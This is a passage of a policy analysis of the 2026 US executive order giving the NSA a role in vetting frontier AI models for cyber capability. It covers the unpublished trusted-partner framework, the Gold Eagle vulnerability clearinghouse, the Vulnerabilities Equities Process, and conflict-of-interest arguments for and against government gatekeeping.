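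According to these people, the framework covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. "Closed-source" means customers can use the model but cannot download it. Axios found no clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk", so officials seem to have a lot of room to decide what is covered. It is also unclear how these conditions fit with the order, which covers models based on cyber ability alone. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

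The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This makes practical sense, since a list of approved users means little once a model is available to all. But Nolan notes that Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot keep releasing open models not far behind the best American ones. The framework does nothing to slow attackers who use those models, so it can give defenders a head start only as long as open models stay behind. Some smaller American developers of open models also fear that customers will prefer closed ones that appear to have government approval, and they do not know whether they could submit their own models.

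Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also heard that "employees" would have limited access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's staff. The logs could guard against misuse by an agency, depending on what they record and who may read them, but neither is public. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The tests are then more likely to match what customers will get, and agencies get a working tool instead of an early version.

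Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department did more than any other part of government to publish its findings on advanced models. Administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Commerce has only a consulting role under section 3. Tech Policy Press contrasts the arrangement with drug approval and car safety regulation, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is fair for the choice of partners but weaker for the tests, because a published test of hacking ability could show attackers which skills to look for in a model and let developers train for the test.

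The public knows least about the trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies as eager to join a programme that outsiders do not understand. Axios could not establish which organisations would qualify or whether any foreign governments would. In October the Federation of American Scientists still found no public criteria. The order gives one hint about who might benefit. It tells CISA to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. That instruction does not make any of them trusted partners, and a small hospital would need skilled staff to use such a model.

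The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about it, and a bill called the FRONTIER Act would replace it with a civilian-led system.

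### Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July. Its launch statement (White House, 2026) listed the Treasury, Homeland Security through CISA, and the Department of War as the agencies involved, along with unnamed infrastructure companies and open-source groups. The statement did not name the NSA, which is part of the Department of War and had a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse.

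No statute created Gold Eagle, which depends on the existing powers and budgets of the agencies that run it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. A senior White House official told reporters that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 made Gold Eagle possible, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The act protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share threat information with the government or each other. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed it. The law firm Wiley suggested in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that contracts with the participants might provide some of the same protection.

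Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check its equipment and finds a flaw in a router. It can choose to report the flaw to Gold Eagle, whose software checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. Some reports qualify for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to write a patch. Those reports become cases in an older system called VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, whose analysts have passed reports from finders to software makers for decades. Engineers from government and industry help decide which flaws are most urgent and help fix them. Gold Eagle then distributes the patch, or advice for owners who cannot install it.

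Gold Eagle is also supposed to look for flaws itself, using closed models such as Mythos, and to keep its members from all searching the same code.

Many experts doubt that Gold Eagle can do much of this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, says in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that the centre at Carnegie Mellon lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Researchers outside Gold Eagle will keep searching whatever code they like. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first and to go to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and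 partnerships under Trump.

The Treasury's leading role also puzzles them. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain the choice, but researchers and software makers have worked for years with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon centre, not with the Treasury. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris adds that a central office cannot set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She also argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. By her count, software makers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported, though she notes that the company's public figures were out of date.

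Her most serious warning is about theft. A store of unpatched flaws from many companies would be worth more to a foreign spy service than almost any single company's files. The Shadow Brokers showed in 2017 that even the NSA can lose its exploits. Officials said in July that they were still building a way to share information about flaws with the people who need it without leaks.

The critics are more positive about warnings and patches. Lorenc thinks telling people about a flaw and how to respond is an important job for government, and Cybersecurity Dive points out that officials know what foreign hackers are after and which industries criminals are attacking. Much of that knowledge comes from intelligence agencies, so the ranking of urgent flaws would probably be worse if the NSA had no part in Gold Eagle.

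### Whether a reported flaw could reach the NSA's hackers

The bank's report could plausibly reach the NSA before the router's maker has a patch. The White House wants Gold Eagle to deliver information to defenders across the federal government, and the NSA's defensive side would have a good reason to ask about a flaw in a router that military bases use. The NSA's defenders and hackers also work together on some operations, so the hackers might see the report too. It is not publicly known whether a reported flaw has ever been passed on this way.

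Neither the executive order nor the launch statement limits what an agency may do with a reported flaw. But the 2015 Act broadly allows agencies to use information that companies share under it only for cybersecurity, which it defines as protecting systems and data, and for dealing with certain serious threats and crimes. These limits appear to forbid the most obvious misuse, such as using the bank's report to break into a foreign ministry and read its mail, provided the report counts as shared under the Act and the Act or an equivalent contract is in force.

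The rule has weak points. It covers what companies hand over, but probably not the flaws that Gold Eagle finds through its own scanning. An agency might also argue that spying on foreign hackers protects American systems. And if an NSA team learned only that a certain router had a serious flaw, it could use its own AI model to find the flaw in the router's code, and it would be very hard to prove afterwards where the idea had come from.

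The VEP would do little to fill these gaps. Gold Eagle exists to get reports of flaws to makers, and the VEP no longer applies once the router's maker has the report, however long the patch takes.

The rules are less clear for the days before anyone tells the maker. The charter applies to flaws that the government has newly discovered, and it is unclear whether a flaw that a bank hands over counts. Flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself seem to count, but the exemption for flaws that government researchers intend to report immediately would probably cover them. If the NSA wanted to keep a flaw from the maker so that it could go on using it, that exemption would no longer apply, and the NSA should have to make its case to the board. It would also have to stop the bank and the analysts at Carnegie Mellon from telling the maker. Suppressing a reported flaw would therefore be difficult, and much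 harder than using it quietly while the maker works on a patch.

### The VEP and the AI framework compared

The table compares the VEP with the arrangement for early access to AI models. Where the table lists no rule for early access, the unpublished framework may contain one.

| | VEP | Early access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Equities Review Board of ten members, by majority vote if they cannot agree | NSA director decides which models are covered; developer and government choose trusted partners together |
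| Criteria | Public list of questions, without weights | Classified tests and threshold for models; no public criteria for partners |
| Deadlines | One to seven business days for most steps; none for the board's decision or an appeal | Government access for up to 30 days before partners; no known limit on how long partners have the model before everyone else |
| Appeal | Agencies can appeal through the National Security Council; software makers and the public cannot | None in the order |
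| Publication | Charter public since 2017, except a classified annex; votes secret | Order public; framework still unpublished in mid-October 2026 |
| Reporting | Yearly report to Congress, with an unclassified appendix | None required by the order |

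## The case that a government with hacking agencies cannot be a fair gatekeeper

An old legal rule holds that nobody may judge their own case, however honest they are. The usual reason, given in a Santa Clara University article on conflicts of interest in government, is that people can hardly tell whether they are being fair once their own interests are involved. The NSA and other US agencies hold secret exploits. When the government helps decide whether a software maker may use an AI model that could find the flaws behind those exploits, it is also helping decide whether its own tools will keep working. On this view, the government should stay out of such decisions, even if its officials are decent.

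### Conflict without bad faith

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), explains why decency is not enough in medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's account, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a secondary one might be shares in a drug company. Owning the shares is usually legitimate. The conflict exists even if the doctor prescribes perfectly, because the definition depends on the risk, not on what the doctor does.

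The committee had practical reasons for ignoring motives. Outsiders can rarely discover them, and the motives behind institutional decisions are "usually even more opaque" than those of individuals. Judging people by their results does not work well either. Patients often cannot assess a decision, experts may be able to assess it only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. Choosing which of two software companies gets an AI model first will probably often be a close call.

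According to the National Academies, a conflict of interest is more likely to lead to undue influence when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the decision-maker has more discretion. The possible harm grows with the number of people affected and shrinks if someone independent reviews the decisions. The early-access scheme does badly on most of these measures. Hacking is a permanent mission of the NSA, the executive order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, millions of people may use a partner's product, and a company left off the list cannot appeal.

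One objection is that the NSA spies because the law requires it to, and its officials do not personally profit from it. The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties each have a fair claim to come first. Their example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential but also wants to stop the patient from infecting someone else. The choice is hard, but nobody would disqualify the doctor from making it. If spying and defending are equal public duties, the NSA is in the same position.

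Critics can answer that the government has already ranked the two duties. The White House's 2017 charter puts the public's interest in cybersecurity first, and the 2026 order does not include preserving exploits among the aims for choosing AI partners. This answer is stronger for AI access than for the VEP, since the charter directs the board to weigh a flaw's intelligence value.

### Three ways the interest could affect access

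The simplest concern is delay, since an agency that holds exploits gains from each month in which defenders lack the best tools. Trump's executive order limits the government's time alone with a model to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, White House adviser David Sacks said the change would let companies take part without postponing their releases. That leaves little room for delay if officials keep to the limit. But delay also keeps a model from criminals, so an honest gatekeeper will sometimes want it too.

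A gatekeeper could also choose recipients who are unlikely to fix the flaws it uses. It could fill the list with organisations that run software and leave out some that write it. A hospital with an AI model may find a flaw in its router, but it has to ask the maker for a patch, and many hospitals would not reach that step. In a security think tank's annotations to the order (CNAS, 2026), Vivek Chilukuri wrote that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the best practices of a decade ago, and he doubted that they could keep pace with new models and patch what the models found. A list full of hospitals would look generous but might produce few patches. A well-meaning official might draw up the same list, because the order names rural hospitals among those that need help.

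The third way is for an agency to use flaws before they are patched, which it can do without interfering with anyone's access. It can find the flaws with a model it gets early, or hear about flaws other people have found with one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) what the government proposed to do with a model it received 30 days early. Gold Eagle could also give the government early knowledge of flaws, since the White House order assigns it to discover them as well as collect reports of them.

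Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that if only the attackers know of a flaw, "it's pretty open season". The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Officials have said that the agency is testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks and testing its ability to find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

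The agency's early knowledge of flaws does defenders less direct harm than delay, because it doesn't hold up their patches. But it is harder to prevent, since the agency would still have it even under a perfectly fair access list. It also gives the agency a reason to tolerate slow repairs.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a router maker asks for access to a model one year before its general release. The gatekeeper expects the company to find and fix flaws that would otherwise cost router owners $40 million. Letting another company use the model also adds a risk of theft or misuse, which the gatekeeper values at $10 million. A neutral gatekeeper sees a net benefit of $30 million and grants the company access.

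A second gatekeeper makes the same estimates but is also keeping a flaw in the router secret. It expects the flaw to yield intelligence worth $60 million during the year and thinks there is a 60% chance that the maker would find and fix the flaw with the model's help. Admitting the company would therefore cost the gatekeeper an expected $36 million in lost intelligence, so it refuses.

| | Neutral gatekeeper | Gatekeeper with a retained flaw |
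|---|---|---|
| Damage to router owners prevented | $40 million | $40 million |
| Risk of theft or misuse | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Expected loss of intelligence | Not counted | −$36 million |
| Net value of admitting the maker | $30 million | −$6 million |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse |

With these numbers, the retained flaw has to be worth more than $50 million to cause a refusal, but a much less valuable flaw can change a ranking. Suppose one place is left, and admitting a company that makes payroll software would bring a net benefit of $25 million. The neutral gatekeeper still picks the router maker, by a margin of $5 million. The gatekeeper with hacking agencies prefers the payroll company once the retained flaw is worth more than about $8.3 million, because 60% of that is $5 million. It could defend the choice with good reasons, since the two companies are close. A conflict of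 interest might therefore have most of its effect on the order of the queue, where a small interest is enough and nobody has to be refused outright.

The example does not show that any agency has behaved like this, and different numbers would give a different answer. The second gatekeeper may even be right. If the intelligence is worth $60 million to the public, refusing the router maker leaves the country $6 million better off, and the neutral gatekeeper has ignored something that matters. But refusing is a mistake if the agency has overrated its own exploit. If the intelligence is worth only $30 million, the expected loss is $18 million, and admitting the router maker would leave the country $12 million better off. Few people outside the agency could correct its estimate.

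The example also assumes that whoever chooses the partners knows about the flaw. A Treasury official probably would not, and the developer, which chooses the partners with the government, almost certainly would not. An NSA colleague could still recommend the payroll company without explaining why. The example further assumes that the flaw will stay secret for the whole year if the router maker is kept out. If someone else's AI model will find it within three months, the exploit is worth perhaps $15 million, the expected loss falls to $9 million, and even the second gatekeeper admits the router maker.

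### Who makes the argument

Civil-liberties groups developed much of this case against the VEP. After the Shadow Brokers first released what appeared to be NSA tools, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published *The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is Unaccountable, Secretive, and Nonbinding*. The EFF argued that when the NSA keeps a flaw, it bets that no hostile state or criminal will find the same one, and risks the security of hundreds of millions of other people if it is wrong. The EFF accepted that the government may sometimes keep flaws and even buy them, but it wanted a process that could force the NSA to disclose flaws and enough transparency for the public to see whether the bets were good ones.

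Jennifer Granick, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, came closer to the conflict-of-interest argument in *Trump's New Cybersecurity Rules Are Better Than Obama's* (2017). She welcomed the new charter but thought its design would still tend to favour attack. She argued that many of the charter's questions, such as how likely a hostile hacker is to find the same flaw, require a lot of guesswork, and that the officials making these guesses will be "strongly influenced by what they're getting graded on". Those whose job is to spy on other countries will tend to guess that a flaw is worth keeping, while those whose job is to prevent data breaches will tend to guess the opposite.

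Granick also argued that military, intelligence and police agencies vastly outnumber civilian ones on the board. This argument is weaker because she counted Homeland Security in the first group and left out Treasury, Energy and the budget office. The point about grading does not depend on the count, and it explains how honest officials could favor the same side in case after case without noticing.

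Other groups were more favorable. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, commended the government for the charter's transparency. In *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), New America also welcomed the charter's release but warned that any administration could undo the rules "with the stroke of a pen", and asked Congress to put them into law.

The NSA's role in AI under the 2026 order has drawn similar criticism. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026), who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that an intelligence agency will help "decide which outside organizations get privileged early access" to the most capable models. She points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal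 programmes. She expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, objected on behalf of developers. "You can decline the program," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. "You can't decline the label." The NSA applies the label using a classified test that a company cannot see or contest. How much this matters depends on whether the agency labels models whose developers did not request an assessment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that classification gives officials some discretion to widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

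These objections to the order are mainly about secret and unaccountable power. Combined with Granick's point about the VEP, they become an argument about conflict of interest. If officials' jobs bias their guesses about individual flaws, the same bias could affect their decisions about who gets an AI tool that can find thousands of them.

### Bias, appearance and secrecy

Critics often conflate the claims that the government is biased, that it looks biased, and that nobody can tell whether it is. Each claim requires different evidence. Showing actual bias would require finding decisions that came out differently because of the government's interest in hacking. The conflict-of-interest argument does not depend on such decisions because it is about the risk of bias.

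Thompson argues in *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics* (2015), a speech first given to US government ethics officers in 1991, that appearances matter morally. Citizens cannot see into an official's mind, so "appearances are often the only window that citizens have on official conduct". Thompson's example is Alan Cranston, a senator under investigation for helping a banker who had raised money for him. Cranston protested that nobody else could judge his conduct because nobody else had been there. Thompson considers that attitude out of place in a democracy. An intelligence official who says that only insiders know what a flaw is worth makes much the same protest, but with a better reason, because explaining the decision in public could destroy the flaw's value.

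Thompson treats a suspicion as damning only when it rests on circumstances that experience has shown to lead to wrongdoing. There is plenty of such experience with politicians who accept favours, but far less with intelligence agencies that choose who gets security tools, so the inference from appearance to misconduct is weaker here. The National Academies likewise warn that a loose rule against "perceived" conflicts lets uninformed people bring unfair charges. The appearance can still do damage, because a foreign router maker that suspects the NSA may refuse to report its routers' flaws to Gold Eagle, even if the agency would never have misused them.

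The easiest claim to support is that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency is acting fairly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei, who compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, could not establish why officials keep it hidden. A careful regulator would slow a model that was dangerous, but an agency would also slow one to protect its exploits. Outsiders who know only that a model was slowed cannot tell which reason applies.

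If nobody can tell whether the government is biased, critics do not know that it is, and officials cannot expect the public to trust that they are fair. Thompson would put the burden of proof on the officials, because they control the information. Proven bias would justify replacing the gatekeeper, while secrecy might only justify letting independent reviewers with security clearances examine its decisions.

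### Replies

Defenders of the government's role say that every gatekeeper has interests. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos gave unusual power to a single company. An AI company has customers to please and competitors it might prefer not to help. Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that Project Glasswing was one of the first attempts by a private company to run something like its own vulnerabilities equities process, and he expected it to be as hard as the government's.

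Every gatekeeper has interests, as every judge does, but courts still remove a judge who owns shares in the defendant because that interest bears so directly on the decision. A company that denies a competitor early access does not gain a way into the computers of the competitor's customers, whereas an agency that denies a software maker access can keep using an exploit it already has against that software maker's customers. The difference is smaller if the company also sells its model to the agency and wants to keep the contract.

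A better reply is that a conflict of interest can be managed without excluding anyone. The National Academies give the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and wants to help run its first clinical trial. A medical centre may allow this, as an exception and with safeguards, because the scientist's knowledge may be needed to keep the trial safe. VandeHei makes a similar case for the NSA, calling it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell was less sure that any agency had that skill and staff, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). If VandeHei is right, that is a strong argument for having the NSA run the tests, but a much weaker one for letting it influence the choice of partners, because that choice depends more on knowing whose software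 people rely on than on knowing how to break into it.

The order already divides some of the power. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the White House chief of staff has a role in designating covered models. Sharing a decision helps if the other participants are independent, but these all answer to the same president, and several use intelligence that the NSA collects.

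Disclosing the conflict would help only a little. Archon Fung and Thompson, whose work the Ash Center summarises, say that disclosure is useful but often insufficient, since the public may not notice the conflict or may be unable to act on it. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which disclosure made matters worse, because advisers felt free to give more biased advice once they had warned their listeners. The NSA's hacking is already widely known, but a router maker placed fortieth in the queue for access would still not know why.

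But strict exclusion can be foolish too. Fung and Thompson mention an economist whom the government barred from working on student loan policy because she had a student loan, like tens of millions of other Americans. A rule that kept everyone with government hacking experience away from these models would exclude many of the people best able to judge them.

The last reply is that the state may have more to gain from defence than from attack. In the invented example, if American military bases also used the router and a fix would save them $20 million, the second gatekeeper's result would rise from minus $6 million to plus $14 million, and it would admit the maker out of self-interest. The recent behaviour of the NSA, which itself breaks codes, fits this reply. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break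 widely used encryption. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. On 2 December it told the operators of national security systems to immediately adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*.

That is evidence of a defensive interest, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Several companies already knew about the weaknesses, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the government's own secrets were at risk, so the NSA had little to gain by staying quiet. It may gain much more by staying quiet about a home router flaw that only it knows about, and its defensive mission does not directly cover the households that own the router.

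Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, suggest a different reason for doubting that a biased gatekeeper could do much harm. Ferren reads the order as an attempt to give defenders a head start but, like Katie Moussouris, thinks defenders have more trouble patching flaws than finding them. A water plant that would not install the fix anyway loses little by getting the model late. This reasoning applies less to a large software maker that can repair its own code within days and send the patch to millions of customers. Such a company gains the most from early access, and excluding it would do the most to keep an exploit working.

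## The case for letting the government weigh attack against defence

Supporters of the government's role agree that it has interests in both attack and defence, and think that is why it should decide. Microsoft knows roughly how many customers a Windows flaw endangers, but not which foreign ministries' communications the NSA can read because of it. Only a government can weigh the danger to customers against the intelligence gained. If it had to ignore the intelligence, it would get some cases wrong, as the neutral gatekeeper may have done in the router example.

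### What an exploit is worth

Rob Joyce defended weighing attack against defence when he released the VEP charter in November 2017. His statement, the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, says governments have a "dual charge" to be able to pursue even the most capable hackers and to make their country's systems harder to attack. Exploits help investigators identify attackers and collect evidence of crimes. An agency that gets into a criminal group's server may also see which hospitals the group has broken into and warn them, but it could lose that access if a patch fixed the flaw it used.

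Joyce called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep looking for them. He also thought US disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws that rivals use, since officials cannot see what rivals have found. But that is also a reason for caution, because officials cannot be sure that rivals haven't found the flaw they are keeping.

He also rejected the opposite policy. He wrote that many countries keep every flaw they find, which he did not consider responsible. He denied that the United States had "massive stockpiles" and promised yearly reports that would support his denial.

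Aitel and Tait (2016), in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, went much further. They wrote it in the week the Shadow Brokers first released what appeared to be NSA tools. Tait had worked for GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. They argue that critics misunderstand how agencies use exploits. Finding a flaw is hard, but turning it into a tool that works reliably against modern defences is much harder, and few people can do it. They say an agency needs about two years to put a flaw to full use. Michael Daniel had asked in 2014 whether agencies could use a flaw briefly and then disclose it. Aitel and Tait call this "mindbogglingly terrible", because the agency would lose the flaw just as it was becoming useful.

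They also say that disclosing a flaw exposes past operations as well as ending future access through it. Suppose the NSA used a router flaw to enter a foreign ministry's network in 2025 and reports the flaw to the maker in 2027. The maker releases a patch, and security companies publish the traffic pattern that an attack using the flaw produces. If the ministry has kept recordings of its network traffic, its staff can search them for that pattern, find the machines the NSA entered and remove whatever it left there. They may also learn a technique to use against others.

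An agency that cannot hack must get its intelligence some other way. It might have to send people to plant listening devices, at the risk of their lives, or collect communications in bulk, including those of many innocent people.

Aitel and Tait see little benefit to offset these drawbacks. Fixing one flaw hardly improves a program that contains many others, and they knew of no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese hackers were using the same flaws as US agencies. Most break-ins do not involve a zero-day. Taxpayers also pay to find flaws for some of the world's richest companies, which then release patches when it suits them.

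They still call the VEP broken and say that properly understanding hundreds of flaws a year would take an expert staff of thousands. They would rather the government set broad goals, such as giving the Department of Defense first claim on flaws in products commonly used in Iran. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that the process exists to bring in concerns beyond those of the intelligence community.

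Aitel and Tait are more convincing about the drawbacks of disclosure than about how little it achieves. Nine months after they wrote, WannaCry spread through a flaw that the NSA had kept for more than five years. The attackers used the NSA's stolen exploit, so the lack of overlap between the flaws Americans find and those foreigners find protected nobody. Aitel and Tait accept that an agency should consider disclosure when it thinks an exploit has leaked.

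AI has also weakened two of their premises. Models such as Mythos Preview can now write exploits, so the skill is less scarce, and an agency that gives up one exploit may be able to replace it sooner. Software makers also no longer have to fix flaws one at a time. Aitel and Tait wrote that the case for disclosure would be stronger if the NSA reported flaws in bundles of hundreds, and Mozilla has since fixed hundreds at once with Mythos Preview's help.

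### Hacking instead of built-in weaknesses

Police have a different argument for using flaws. A 1994 US law required telephone companies to build a wiretapping interface into their switches. As people moved to internet calls and encrypted messages, the FBI warned that it was "going dark" and asked for similar interfaces in internet software.

*Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) argued that mandating a wiretap interface for the police would be a disaster, because anyone else who got into the interface could use it too. In Greece, intruders used the one in a mobile phone network to listen to senior officials, including the prime minister. The paper proposed that police with a wiretap order should instead break into the suspect's device through an existing flaw. Software will contain flaws whatever the police do, so this adds no new weakness to everyone else's phone, whereas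 a mandated interface would add one and leave the old flaws in place.

People who want the government to keep flaws can cite this argument only in part, because Bellovin and colleagues also want police to report every flaw to the software's maker at once. They think police could still use the flaw for some time, because patches take time to be released and installed. Research they cite put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 312 days. Under their proposal, police would report more flaws as they hacked more. An agency could ask a court to delay a report only in an emergency as grave as a kidnapping, and would have 48 hours to do so.

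They do not allow this latitude for routers. They write that flaws in network equipment are so dangerous that the maker should "without question" be told immediately. Under their rule, the police would have had no decision to make about the hypothetical router flaw, but the rule was not written for intelligence agencies.

The proposal depends on people finding flaws faster than makers repair them, as they still do in 2026. But criminals can also use a reported flaw during the months it remains open to police. Bellovin and colleagues did not trust the Justice Department to write its own exceptions, since it would lose out whenever a tool stopped working, and they preferred a law passed by Congress. Their case for government hacking is strong, but it gives little support to keeping flaws secret or to letting the agencies that do the hacking set the rules.

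### The Windows flaw of 2020

In January 2020 the NSA disclosed a flaw in the part of Windows 10 and two server versions that checks digital certificates, which computers use to recognise secure websites and the makers of programs. An attacker could forge a certificate to pass off a malicious program as the work of a trusted company, or to sit between a user and a secure website and read the traffic. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA* (2020), Will Ackerly, a former NSA technology architect, called the potential damage "pretty close to as bad as you can get". Because the NSA intercepts communications, it would have been unusually well placed to exploit the flaw itself.

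The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 January, and CISA gave most federal agencies ten business days to install it. The NSA later confirmed that it had used the VEP, according to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020). Neither the agency nor Microsoft had seen anyone exploit the flaw. No known theft or attack forced the NSA to disclose it, whereas the agency disclosed the WannaCry flaw only after thieves had taken its tools.

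The government therefore sometimes chooses defence over attack, though it is harder to say how much the NSA gave up by disclosing the flaw, or how quickly it did so. In *A Very Important Patch Tuesday*, Ziring, the technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity arm, says that the agency shared the flaw "quickly and responsibly", but he does not say when the agency found it. The NSA had been examining Windows because the US government planned to use it, so the government's own networks were at risk.

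The NSA also chose to publicise this case. It had reported flaws before but had never let a company credit it in public. Anne Neuberger, then its director of cybersecurity, said the agency accepted credit this time partly to build trust, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft patches critical Windows vulnerability* (2020). She said it would judge each situation on its merits when asked whether more such reports would follow. An agency that wants to be trusted will naturally publicise a disclosure that makes it look good. The case is decent evidence that the NSA's defenders can prevail when a flaw threatens government computers, but weak evidence that they can when the flaw is in a home router.

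### From flaws to AI models

Supporters can extend the argument to early access, starting with what the government knows about attackers. When OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption weaknesses that led to the NSA's December warning, they consulted the government about what to disclose and when (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had information relevant to that decision. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A future break could therefore expose messages people are sending today. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

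A company alone would have found it hard to judge how urgent the warning was. But the government did not handle the warning smoothly. It called for faster upgrades and said on the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that mixed messages from officials and companies left even experts struggling to judge the danger. VandeHei reports that the administration also asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption, and he links the request to fear of Chinese theft. A pause might also suit an agency that wanted to be the only one able to read other people's messages, though nothing public suggests that this was the reason.

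The government also has an electoral mandate. Americans can vote out a president who handles these models badly, but not the head of Anthropic. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said in December that AI companies must act in the interest of "the American people and the world", as they had promised in the White House Accord. Six companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The mandate would count for more if voters could see how officials use it, since they cannot punish a bad choice of partners without knowing who the partners are.

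The most practical argument is the NSA's expertise. Bellovin and colleagues, who were wary of government secrecy, thought that the NSA's defensive side could judge how dangerous a flaw was and that the FBI could not. They thought duplicating that expertise was neither possible nor sensible. VandeHei's claim that only the NSA can test the best models goes further and may be too strong. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested advanced models, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) discussed the reported halt to the centre's publications. AI companies reported their progress on encryption to both the centre and the NSA.

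### What the NSA and its supporters want

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all the AI models and would "take advantage of that". According to Defense One, he said the NSA had used AI for decades but the new models could do far more, and the agency was talking to many of the companies that make them. He did not say which models it was using or whether any company had let it use one before release.

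"Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing classified networks with it. The NSA has reason to want several suppliers, since parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 for a time during the administration's export dispute with Anthropic. Kosiba promised that people would always check the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law. Those checks guard against unlawful surveillance, but they would not stop the NSA from lawfully using a flaw before the software's maker had a patch, or from advising against giving a company early access.

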